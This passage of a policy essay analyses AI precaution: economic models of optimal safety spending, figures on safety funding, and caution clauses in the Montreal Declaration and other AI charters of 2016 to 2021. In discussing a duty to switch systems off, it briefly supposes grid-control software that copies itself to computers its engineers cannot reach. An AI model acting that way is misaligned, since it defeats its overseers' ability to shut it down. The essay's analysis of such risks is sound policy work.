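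Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that would materialize after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones counts only people alive today and assumes that AI goes ahead regardless. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes.

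| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

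Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises optimal spending by a little under half, so even in a model built to justify mitigation, effort should not be proportional to expected impact. Optimal spending is also below the baseline both when spending does little to reduce the risk and when it is very effective.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The zeros came from runs that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and cut the share of zeros to 13%.

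Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The weak point is the assumption about how effective the money would be. Jones assumes, rather than estimates from evidence, that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. An average over such a wide range mainly reflects the width of the range. The one in three runs with no spending is as much a result of the model as the 8.1% is, and which of them describes the real world depends on how effective safety research actually is. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* column, puts 1% of American GDP at about $300 billion and notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend so much. The baseline 15.8% would be over $4.7 trillion a year, and it is hard to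 imagine safety research using that much without wasting most of it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach even stronger conclusions with another economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. If nobody can stop AI, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on the lowest expert estimates of it. They call the current underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the 10% figure comes from comparing a risky future with a guaranteed good one, and nobody can currently buy that guarantee. Growiec and Prettner show how much people should want the risk removed, but they leave open Soares's question of how much of it money can remove.

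### What people spend

Actual spending is hard to compare with these figures because the records are incomplete. The *New York Times* column cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese, who estimated from grant databases that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. That is about 0.03% of the $300 billion that Jones's lower figure implies.

Funding has since grown a great deal. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a funding platform's regularly updated directory of philanthropic donors, lists donations totalling about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total probably overstates funding for AI safety work. It counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another. More than half of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose $1 billion is an allocation to catastrophic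 risks in general. Manifund expects another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI resilience programme also includes biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By November, the foundation had not published a list of that programme's grants. But the bulletin also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

Spending on AI development is far larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but most of the growth is for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as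 in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power had reached roughly $800 billion by October 2026, according to a calculation from its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the four largest builders of data centres invest almost $400 for every dollar that philanthropists give to AI safety. Principle 21, however, ties effort to the size of a risk rather than the size of an industry, so a harmless industry would need no mitigation however much it spent. The later proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead called for a fixed share of research budgets.

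The missing figures for the companies' own safety work might change the comparison considerably. If OpenAI put 5% of its $50 billion of computing power into safety research, the share Gan assumes for a typical starting point, that alone would be $2.5 billion, more than all the donations Manifund expects. Outsiders can't tell whether it does. Bill Hibbard complained in 2017 that the public had to take such things on trust.

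$1.85 billion is about 0.6% of the $300 billion in Jones's model. In roughly two thirds of his simulations, philanthropic spending is too low by a factor of at least 160, and in the other third almost all of it should stop. Adding a few billion dollars of in-house work would not change the comparison much. The case that spending falls short is strong for anyone who accepts a risk of around 1% and thinks that safety research accomplishes something, but the model contains little to persuade anyone who doubts either.

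The growth in donations doesn't show that funders have based their giving on expected impact. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the largest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. The paper asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading laboratories lost 80% of their value. One reply was that money for safety would matter less then. That may be true if the crash also halted AI progress, but share prices can fall just because investors doubt future profits, and the systems already built would remain as dangerous as before.

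## The prudence principle of the Montreal Declaration

Asilomar Principle 21 left developers to decide how much mitigation was enough. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian set of AI principles from December 2018, is more specific. Its eighth principle, on prudence, has five sub-clauses, one of which applies to every AI system before release.

### From seven values to ten principles

The Université de Montréal launched the project at a public forum in November 2017 with a draft by a committee of academics. The draft had one sentence for each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The organisers kept the sentences simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete them, according to the project's mid-term report, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable*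 (2018).

More than 500 people took part in about 15 workshops between February and April 2018. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, groups of five to eight discussed invented scenarios set in 2025 and then proposed remedies. In one scenario, a robot called Vigilo looked after an elderly woman with dementia and let her family see everything it recorded. In another, a couple's household devices sent data on their eating and sleeping habits to their health insurer.

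The draft had no principle of prudence. The closest it came was its responsibility principle, under which AI developers should work against the risks of their innovations. The idea of a separate principle appears in the mid-term report of June 2018, under a heading that ended in a question mark. Participants had regularly questioned whether they could trust AI. They doubted that the data were representative and the conclusions valid, and they worried about hacking. One participant warned that, because an algorithm seems scientific, people might forget it can be wrong, and added the word "prudence".

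In the final report, *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) lists prudence among the issues that had led to new principles and again connects it with trust and reliability. The drafters therefore adopted prudence as a principle between June and December, when the university presented a Declaration with ten principles and 62 sub-clauses.

The participant who asked for prudence was worried about users who believe a machine too readily, but the final principle applies to the people who develop AI. The change is defensible because developers can usually do more than users about a faulty system, although no clause of principle 8 deals with misplaced trust. The final text also moves the duty to work against risks from the responsibility principle to the prudence principle, and the responsibility principle is about keeping human beings answerable for decisions.

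Three other proposals are not in the ten principles. Some workshop participants proposed a moratorium. Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, reports that Quebec's professional order of engineers wanted designers to build shut-off mechanisms into AI systems. The draft had called for responsible control over the autonomy of computer systems.

The Declaration had a much broader base than the Asilomar list, whose organisers consulted only their own guests. The Montreal participants were also only consulted, though, and a committee wrote the text. The committee's leader, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, later told Canadian members of parliament that companies must stop wanting to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts (testimony on openparliament.ca). One member of his own committee, the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau, also directed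 Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

### The five sub-clauses

Principle 8 of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) begins with the general rule that everyone involved in developing AI "must exercise caution" by anticipating the harmful consequences of its use "as far as possible" and taking "appropriate measures" to avoid them. This rule has all four of Sandin's parts and, unlike Asilomar Principle 21, specifies who must act. But it gives a junior programmer and a chief executive the same duty, so each can assume that the other is attending to it.

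The sub-clauses are more precise about what to do, but usually less precise about who should do it.

| Clause | Who | What | When | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 Dual use | Not stated | Develop mechanisms to limit harmful uses of AI research and systems | Not stated | "necessary" |
| 8.2 Publication | Not stated | Restrict public access to the algorithm | Misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable | "prudent" |
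| 8.3 Testing | Not stated, but in practice whoever releases the system | Meet strict requirements and carry out tests | Before the system goes on the market | "must" |
| 8.4 User data | Not stated, but in practice the developer | Guard against misuse of the data and keep them confidential | During development | "must" |
| 8.5 Errors | Public institutions and businesses in sectors that pose a significant danger | Share errors and flaws publicly, worldwide | After discovering them | "should" |

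In clause 8.1, "dual use" means that the same work can do good or harm. The clause covers research as well as finished systems, so it applies earlier than the testing clause. But the "mechanism" it calls for could be anything from an independent review board to a checkbox on a form. Clause 8.4 adds little to the Declaration's separate principle on privacy.

Clause 8.5 is easier to understand alongside clause 5.4, which covers reporting. Suppose a hospital finds that its scan-reading system misses tumours in older patients. Under 5.4 it must tell the authorities, the other parties concerned and the patients affected. Under 8.5 it should also publish the finding so that other hospitals can check their own systems. A security hole needs more care because immediate publication would also inform attackers, and clause 8.5 makes no allowance for the time a repair takes. The sensible course is to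 report the hole to the authorities first and publish it after it is fixed, which the two clauses permit but do not require.

### Severe misuse with a low probability

Clause 8.2 applies only if the misuse would endanger public health or safety and has "a high probability of occurrence". The clause does not specify how high the probability must be.

A hypothetical university laboratory has a program that predicts how viruses will mutate. Vaccine makers want it, but it could also help someone make a virus more contagious. The laboratory puts the chance that anyone will try at 2%, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 80%. A successful attempt would kill a million people. The probability of disaster is therefore 1.6%, and the expected loss is 16,000 lives.

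A misuse with a 2% chance of occurring is not highly probable, so the virus program does not meet the trigger. Suppose another program writes convincing fake prescriptions, and there is an 80% chance that people will use it to obtain drugs and that 20 of them will die. Its expected loss is 16 lives, and it meets the trigger. Clause 8.2 therefore recommends restricting access to the prescription program but not to the virus program, even though the virus program's expected loss is a thousand times greater.

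Under Asilomar's norm of commensurate mitigation, the virus program would deserve far more effort. Whether to keep the program secret depends on how well secrecy works and what benefits would be lost. If open access would save 800 lives through better vaccines, withholding the program is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5% of the expected deaths. Secrecy might not achieve even that small reduction if rival laboratories were about to publish something similar.

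The French text sets a slightly different condition. Clause 8.2 of Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) applies when misuse can represent a serious danger "avec une probabilité élevée" (with a high probability). This seems to mean the probability of the danger, not of the misuse. Clause 5.5, which exempts some government algorithms from publication, supports this reading because its French text refers to a highly probable serious danger "en cas d'usage détourné" (if someone misuses the algorithm). On this reading, it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to attempt misuse. An attempt with the virus program would succeed 80% of the time, so the program would meet the French condition but not the English one.

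The French wording solves the problem only for misuse that is likely to succeed. If there were instead a 40% chance of an attempt and a 4% chance of success, the expected loss would still be 16,000 lives. But neither the attempt nor its success would be highly probable, so the program would not meet the trigger in either language.

The clause does not include the word "only", so the laboratory remains free to withhold its program, and the general duty to take appropriate measures might even require it to. Some threshold is reasonable, since people can misuse almost any program, and a clause that applied to every conceivable misuse would end open publication. But the drafters used the same "high probability" for everything from a local poisoning to a pandemic, when they could have set a lower probability for graver harms, as Alan Randall's general form of the precautionary principle allows.

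The harder case is when nobody knows the probability of misuse. A laboratory that cannot estimate it cannot say that it is high, so clause 8.2 gives the laboratory no reason to hold anything back, and uncertainty favours publication. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration was meant to stop people from using uncertainty in this way. This is an odd position for the Montreal Declaration, whose preamble warns against "the illusion that we can master the future through calculations".

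The remedy in clause 8.2 is narrow too, because it covers only public access to an algorithm. A company could keep its program secret, sell it to anyone who paid and still comply. The clause also does not provide for partial or gradual publication, which OpenAI tried with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

### Strict tests before release

Clause 8.3 has no such trigger. An AI system "must meet strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements" and undergo tests before anyone puts it on the market, whether free or for a fee. The tests must not endanger lives or damage people's quality of life, reputation or psychological integrity, and they must be open to "the relevant public authorities and stakeholders".

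This clause applies to every release, even if nobody suspects a hazard. If the test results are poor or inconclusive, the system hasn't met the requirements and should stay off the market, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to release it. The clause comes very close to strong precaution.

The Asilomar principles do not go as far as the Montreal Declaration, because none of them makes evidence of safety a condition of release. Principle 6 calls for verifiable safety only where feasible, and the strict controls apply only to systems designed to improve or copy themselves.

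Opening the tests to authorities also partly answers Bill Hibbard's complaint about having to trust technology elites, because officials who can see the results don't have to take the developer's word for them. But clause 8.3 doesn't specify who sets the requirements, who carries out the tests or who decides whether a system has passed. If the developer does all three, access to the results is much less useful. The Declaration also isn't binding, whereas some later laws required testing.

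Some participants in the consultation supported similar requirements. According to the mid-term report from Université de Montréal, participants at 18 of the 45 workshop tables proposed ways of evaluating AI systems, and certification came up repeatedly. One of the 83 people who answered the online questionnaire went further, writing that nobody should be allowed to sell a system if its creators could not precisely define the scope and limits of its ability to make decisions. Few developers of today's language models could meet that condition. "Strict" requirements are easier to satisfy, because a system can pass a demanding test even when its makers cannot fully explain it.

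One objection is that clause 8.3 covers too much. It requires all AI to be proven safe before sale, a rule the European Commission had refused to apply to products in general. A chess program and a surgical robot both have to meet strict requirements, and only the word "appropriate" in the general duty suggests that the robot needs more testing. Requirements that rose with the possible harm would have been easier to defend.

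In other respects, clause 8.3 covers too little to close the gap in clause 8.2. A company that uses a powerful system only internally does not put it on the market, so the system has no tests to pass. The requirements also concern reliability, security and integrity, which are qualities of a system that works as intended. The virus program might pass every test because it predicts mutations so accurately, but the same accuracy would make it useful to a murderer.

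### "Prudence" and "précaution"

A French reader might have expected principle 8 to be called a *principe de précaution*. According to France's national ethics committee, the CCNE (2021), that phrase entered French legislation in 1995, three years after the Rio conference. France included it in an environmental charter in 2004 and added the charter to the preamble of its constitution in 2005. After scandals over contaminated blood and mad cow disease, people extended the principle from the environment to public health, and they increasingly invoke it for digital technology.

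*Prudence* has no such history. It is the ordinary French word for the care a sensible driver takes, and it doesn't commit anyone to a view about uncertainty or the burden of proof. French law does not apply in Quebec, but a francophone committee that included lawyers would surely have known the other phrase. The drafters do not appear to have explained their choice. They may have wanted to avoid the quarrels over *précaution*, or they may simply have kept the word that workshop participants used.

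The legal historian Olivier Descamps (2024), in *Brève histoire du principe de précaution*, contrasts the prevention of a known risk with precaution against an unknown one, whose probability nobody can assess. By that standard, clause 8.2 is about prevention, since it applies only when someone has judged the probability to be high. Clause 8.3 is closer to precaution, because it requires tests even where no one has identified a danger. The principle's mild title understates clause 8.3, though it suits clause 8.2.

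The English versions of the declaration call this principle both "caution" and "prudence". The 2018 text lists a "caution principle" in its table of contents but heads the page "prudence principle". The project's description of its work uses "caution", while Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the current web version, uses "prudence" in its heading. The principle does not depend on a difference between the two words, and the inconsistency is probably just untidy translation. Clause 8.5 of the English text still contains a French abbreviation, SAAD, for data-gathering systems that the rest of the document calls DAAS, which suggests that someone translated the clause from French and missed the abbreviation.

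### Open research and restricted publication

Under clause 5.10, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but clause 8.2 recommends keeping some of it from the public. The Declaration's introduction states that the ten principles have no hierarchy, so neither clause automatically prevails.

Participants in the consultation also disagreed about openness. Gibert reports that the answer to whether AI research results should be available was an unambiguous yes. One respondent called the hope of keeping powerful results from the "bad guys" a "total pipe dream" that would only put the "good guys" at a disadvantage. In the workshops, however, participants warned twice that transparency about algorithms could make them easier to hack.

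The Montreal Declaration does not rank its values, on the grounds that a fixed order would sacrifice some to others, such as liberty to security, and that moral dilemmas about AI have no single, final solution. Under its rules of interpretation, readers may instead give one principle more weight than another depending on the circumstances, and one principle generally stops applying where another begins to apply.

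Dilhac gave the members of parliament the example of medicine, where he said privacy may count for less if using the data improves patients' health and the patients consent. These conditions come from the principles of well-being and autonomy. A similar argument applies to publication. When misuse is both dangerous and highly probable, prudence outweighs openness and a laboratory can withhold its program from the public, but clause 5.3 still requires that the code be accessible to public authorities for verification.

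These rules give much less guidance on the virus program. Its misuse falls outside clause 8.2 as worded in English, so the specific clause on openness applies and the specific clause on restriction does not. A reader following the instructions could still give more weight to the general duty of caution, because a million deaths would be terrible, or to open research, because vaccines save lives and misuse is unlikely. The drafters wrote an exception for dangerous government algorithms into clause 5.5 but none into clause 5.10. Adding one, with a threshold that fell as the possible harm rose, would have settled the case without ranking any principles.

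### Bengio's reasons in 2018

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a signatory of the Asilomar principles, served on the drafting committee. He explained why he supported the Declaration in an essay, *The Montréal Declaration* (Bengio, 2018), which the website Robohub republished five days after the signing ceremony on 4 December 2018. He wrote that autonomous weapons had concerned him from the start, because machines do not understand the moral context of killing and because such weapons could destabilise the world order. He also worried about job losses and about systems that learn discrimination from biased human behaviour. If police use software to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, for instance, the extra officers will report more crimes there, and the new figures will reinforce the bias.

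Bengio did not expect voluntary principles to be enough. He wrote that researchers were developing algorithms that discriminate less but that governments would have to make businesses use them, and he hoped the Declaration would become the basis for new laws. He also expected AI to transform medicine within ten years. Neither the essay nor the ten principles mention superintelligence or the possibility that people might lose control of AI. By August 2023, Bengio's emphasis had changed. *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* (2024) records that he initiated a conference in Montreal on the major risks of generative AI to society because he was concerned about them.

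## Caution clauses in other charters from 2016 to 2021

The Montreal drafters avoided the word *précaution*, but the European Parliament had already explicitly applied the precautionary principle to robots. On 16 February 2017, a month after the Asilomar conference, it adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robotics. Other charters from the period included duties to shut systems down or stop competing, encouragement for research, and rules for managing risk. Industry and the White House warned that regulators could be too cautious.

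### The precautionary principle by name

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) calls for robots and AI to move from research to the market "after appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle". It also applies the principle to the choice of sites where companies may test robots. The resolution doesn't define the principle, but in European practice its meaning comes largely from the Commission's 2000 communication, which leaves public authorities to decide how much protection people should have.

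An annex contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, with a section headed "Precaution". Under this section, engineers should anticipate the effects of their work on safety and take precautions "proportional to the level of protection". The wording resembles the Commission's "chosen level of protection", but it omits "chosen" and any authority to choose the level. An engineer designing a robot to lift hospital patients would therefore have to decide alone how much protection is enough.

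Another section of the code gives a partial answer, which is that research should not normally expose people to risks "greater than or additional to" those of their ordinary lives. Suppose nurses drop 10 patients in every 100,000 lifts, while the robot drops 5 and crushes 1. Injuries fall from 10 to 6, but crushing is an additional risk, so the robot fails a literal reading of the rule. The rule makes sense for volunteers who gain nothing from an experiment, but not for patients who would be safer with the robot.

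The model licence for designers is stricter. Designers may not deploy a robot unless they have made sure that it works safely and effectively and that its operation is reversible. A research ethics committee should approve any real-world test in advance, so the designer carries the burden of proof. The annex requires this review to be independent of the research. Clause 8.3 of the Montreal Declaration also put the burden of proof on the designer but did not say who would decide whether it had been met.

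None of this had legal force, because Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose a law. The annex was also about robots, and Parliament's definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support", so a language model in a data centre would probably have fallen outside it. Members acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, which is consistent with capability caution, but nothing in the annex depends on that possibility. They also recommended a "gradualist, pragmatic and cautious approach" to lawmaking, to avoid stifling innovation.

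### Duties to stop

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil-society groups, set out 12 principles in its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the guidelines before their release in Brussels that October, according to *Artificial Intelligence Public Voice* (2018), an announcement by the American privacy organisation EPIC. The last principle requires an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible".

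This trigger seems to come too late, since an owner who has lost all control of a system can't switch it off. The clause makes sense only if "control" means directing what the system does, so that an owner can lose control and still switch the system off. For example, software that runs a power grid might change the grid's settings faster than engineers could follow, while they could still disconnect the software. But if it had copied itself to computers the engineers couldn't reach, the duty to switch it off would apply and nobody could carry it out.

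The Public Voice's draft of 9 October, two weeks before the release, had a different trigger. It required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". This would have required action while action could still help, but "will" implies certainty, so an owner could always reply that losing control was merely possible. A duty that applied on credible evidence of a coming loss of control would have required early action without requiring certainty.

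The draft also covered the case of criminals taking over a system, which the final text misses. The owner has lost control of the system, but human control is still possible because the criminals have it, so the final wording does not require the owner to shut it down.

The final text is stronger in other respects. The draft did not require institutions to weigh a system's risks and benefits before using it, whereas the final version allows a system to be deployed "only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks. The Public Voice's explanatory memorandum adds that if an assessment reveals substantial risks, "the project should not move forward". The memorandum does not say what happens when the assessment is inconclusive, so it is weaker than Montreal's requirement that a system meet strict standards. It is also oddly severe, because it disregards the benefits once the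 risks are substantial. Read literally, it would end a project to dispatch ambulances with AI because errors could kill people, even if the system saved many more.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The commitment might typically apply when the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

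OpenAI's clause is one of the few precautionary clauses with a numerical trigger, but the number makes the pledge look more exact than it was. Two honest forecasters could estimate the same rival's chances at 30% and 60%. OpenAI itself would have made the estimate and judged whether the rival was safety-conscious.

Even if the probability is agreed, the clause does not cover the most dangerous race, which is against a reckless rival. OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that had a 60% chance of success within two years, but if that rival were reckless, the pledge wouldn't apply and both would keep racing when time for precautions was shortest. OpenAI had a good reason not to promise help to a reckless project, but the Charter has no other remedy for that case. It also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and the better OpenAI did at that, the less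 likely it was that the pledge would ever apply. OpenAI dropped the pledge in 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

### Research and planning in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, with the endorsement of Peking University, Tsinghua University and several research institutes. Under the heading "Long-term Planning", the principles state that continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged", and that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature.

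The Beijing clause imposes a very light duty, since strategic designs need only be "considered" and research "encouraged". A laboratory that considered a strategic design and rejected it would have complied, as would a ministry that encouraged research without funding any. But the clause also treats systems beyond any assumed upper limit on AI capabilities as a subject for study now, whereas Asilomar's Principle 19, on capability caution, only discourages people from assuming such a limit.

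China's national expert committee on AI governance adopted a similar clause on 17 June 2019, advising people to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). The clause does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The Beijing list is more cautious about jobs, recommending a "cautious attitude" to promoting AI applications that "may have huge impacts on human employment". This clause has a threat, uncertainty, an action and a command, and the action concerns the use of AI rather than research into it. A city government could comply by introducing driverless buses one route at a time. Under another Beijing principle, on "Adaptation and Moderation", governance should match AI's "development status". This proportionality differs from Asilomar's because it scales rules to the technology's progress rather than to the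 expected impact of its risks. A regulator following it might wait for a dangerous capability to appear before preparing for it, which is the delay that the long-term planning clause is meant to prevent.

### Proportionate risk management

Intergovernmental bodies mostly wrote about managing risk. In its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI advised adopting measures in proportion to the size of the risk, and linked the safety measures a system needs to its capabilities. Two months later, in recommendations to policymakers, the group proposed stricter regulation for risks with a higher probability or impact. For unacceptable risks and threats of substantial harm, it recommended a precautionary approach instead, which avoids having to quantify every catastrophic risk.

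The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They call for systematic risk management at every stage of a system's life, with each organisation or person responsible according to their role and ability to act. Asilomar Principle 21 does not specify who should mitigate risks. But the OECD principles say systems should not pose an "unreasonable" safety risk, which is no easier to measure than Asilomar's "commensurate" mitigation. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) called the OECD text bland and found the Beijing text more substantial, partly because it acknowledges the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

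UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021 applies proportionality to the AI system itself as well as to precautions against it. The use of AI should not go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. A school, for instance, could hardly justify scanning every pupil's face to record attendance when a teacher can call a register. Human rights law uses proportionality in the same sense, to test whether an intrusion is needed at all. The recommendation also calls for risk assessment and preventive measures where harm is possible, and for a human to make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

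A company could satisfy one kind of proportionality and fail the other. The school's scanner might be unnecessary even if its data were very well protected. A medical system might be the only way to treat a disease but have safeguards far too weak for its risks. Principle 21 of the Asilomar list deals only with whether safeguards match the risks.

### Arguments for caution about regulation

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members included Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, published its AI policy principles in 2017. They encourage governments to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that may unnecessarily impede responsible AI, according to the text reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. This has the same structure as a precautionary clause because it recommends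 restraint in response to a threat, lost innovation, that the word "may" marks as uncertain.

The council argued mainly that applications of AI vary too widely for a single rule to fit them all, and that heavy regulation can reduce the number of products on the market, especially from start-ups and smaller businesses. It also cited projections that AI would generate between $7 trillion and $13 trillion a year worldwide by 2025, so delay might be expensive. The variety of applications is a good reason to have separate rules for surgery and music recommendations, but it does not show that surgery needs few rules. The point about small firms is stronger, since a $1 million safety test is a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a company with ten employees. Exempting small firms would be a good solution only where their systems can't do much damage.

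The members stood to benefit from this conclusion. Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly* reported that they hoped their pledge would win over critics in Washington. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist then at the University of Tübingen, thinks industry guidelines generally serve to persuade legislators that specific laws are unnecessary. The argument from variety may still be sound, but readers have good reason to treat the dollar figures with care.

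The White House made a more detailed case in a memorandum to federal agencies on how to approach regulating private-sector AI. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), the director of the White House budget office, wrote that agencies must not be so precautionary that they hold AI to "an impossibly high standard", because this would deprive society of AI's benefits and could undermine American leadership in the field. Vought added the argument about leadership to this passage in the final version of November 2020; his January draft had mentioned only the lost benefits there.

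Vought's best argument is that regulators should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, because the existing system has risks too. If AI lessens the risk people would otherwise face, regulations "presumably should permit that application". The robot that reduces injuries from 10 to 6 in every 100,000 lifts would pass this test, although it might fail the European Parliament's code. Banning it would leave four more people injured. This is Cass Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applied to a particular decision, and it succeeds here because the harms on both sides are known and comparable.

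The comparison is less useful when the new system can fail in ways the old one could not. For example, a faulty software update could affect every robot at once, whereas nurses make mistakes individually. Vought partly allowed for this by telling agencies to consider whether AI would change the type of errors. Where no existing system offers a comparison, agencies should evaluate the risks and costs of doing without AI. That helps with a new medical scanner, but much less with a system that has an unknown chance of enabling a catastrophe, because the agency would still need to estimate that chance.

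Elsewhere the memorandum is close to the principles it appears to oppose. It says that the consequences if an AI tool fails, "or for that matter succeed", can help determine how much regulatory effort is appropriate. This is close to saying that mitigation should be commensurate with risk, and the reference to success covers systems that are dangerous because they work. Vought also considered a risk a candidate for regulation if it presents "the possibility of unacceptable harm", separately from cases where expected costs exceed expected benefits. On a natural reading, a grave enough possible harm could justify a rule even without agreement on how probable it is.

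The European Commission had also rejected zero risk, and few people defend an "impossibly high" standard. The practical disagreement is over the burden of proof. The European Parliament wanted safety evaluations before robots reached the market. Vought wanted agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and he noted that holding back might be appropriate. Poor evidence about a product therefore keeps it off the market under Parliament's approach but not under Vought's.

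His arguments also had a limited scope. The final memorandum focuses on "narrow" AI, or systems for specialised tasks. The January draft had gone further by expressly excluding "more theoretical applications" of general AI, including systems that could improve their own cognitive abilities. This exclusion did not breach capability caution, because it did not assume that such systems will never exist. But nobody can fairly cite the memorandum as an official judgement against precaution for highly capable AI. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the document reasoned and its scope reasonable, but expressed concern about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

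### Canada's four impact levels

Canada had already turned proportionality into a working procedure for one kind of AI, automated decision systems used by federal departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The directive took effect in April 2019, and users of the assessment include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Kaye 2024, in *AI Governance on the Ground*).

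Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire in which each answer earns points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project at one of four levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the duties at each level are "proportionate to the impact level".

| Level | Score | Likely effects on people | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
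|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief | Not required | The system may decide | No special approval |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| 3 | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person decides | Head of the department |
| 4 | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person decides | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

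The scheme avoids the main difficulty with Asilomar Principle 21, which is that people disagree about the probability of harm. Officials answer questions such as whom a decision affects and whether anyone can reverse it, rather than estimating a probability and multiplying it by a loss. The score is cruder than an estimate of expected impact, but two officials assessing the same project should get similar scores, and an outsider can check the published answers.

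Carrying out the required safeguards doesn't lower a project's level. Otherwise, a department could add the human reviewer required at level 3, argue that this made the system safe enough for level 2, and then remove the reviewer. The level changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

A more serious weakness is how the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* treats ignorance. Its instructions tell a department that doesn't know an answer to "select the lowest score option". Suppose a system for deciding disability claims would score 54% if officials knew everything about it. That is level 3, so a person must make the final decision. But if officials can't answer questions worth 6 points, the score falls to 48% and the system may refuse claims by itself. Knowing less about the risks therefore reduces the precautions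 officials must take, which weak precaution forbids. The same instruction is strict on questions about existing safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit. A precautionary version would assign the highest score to unanswered questions about risk until they were answered.

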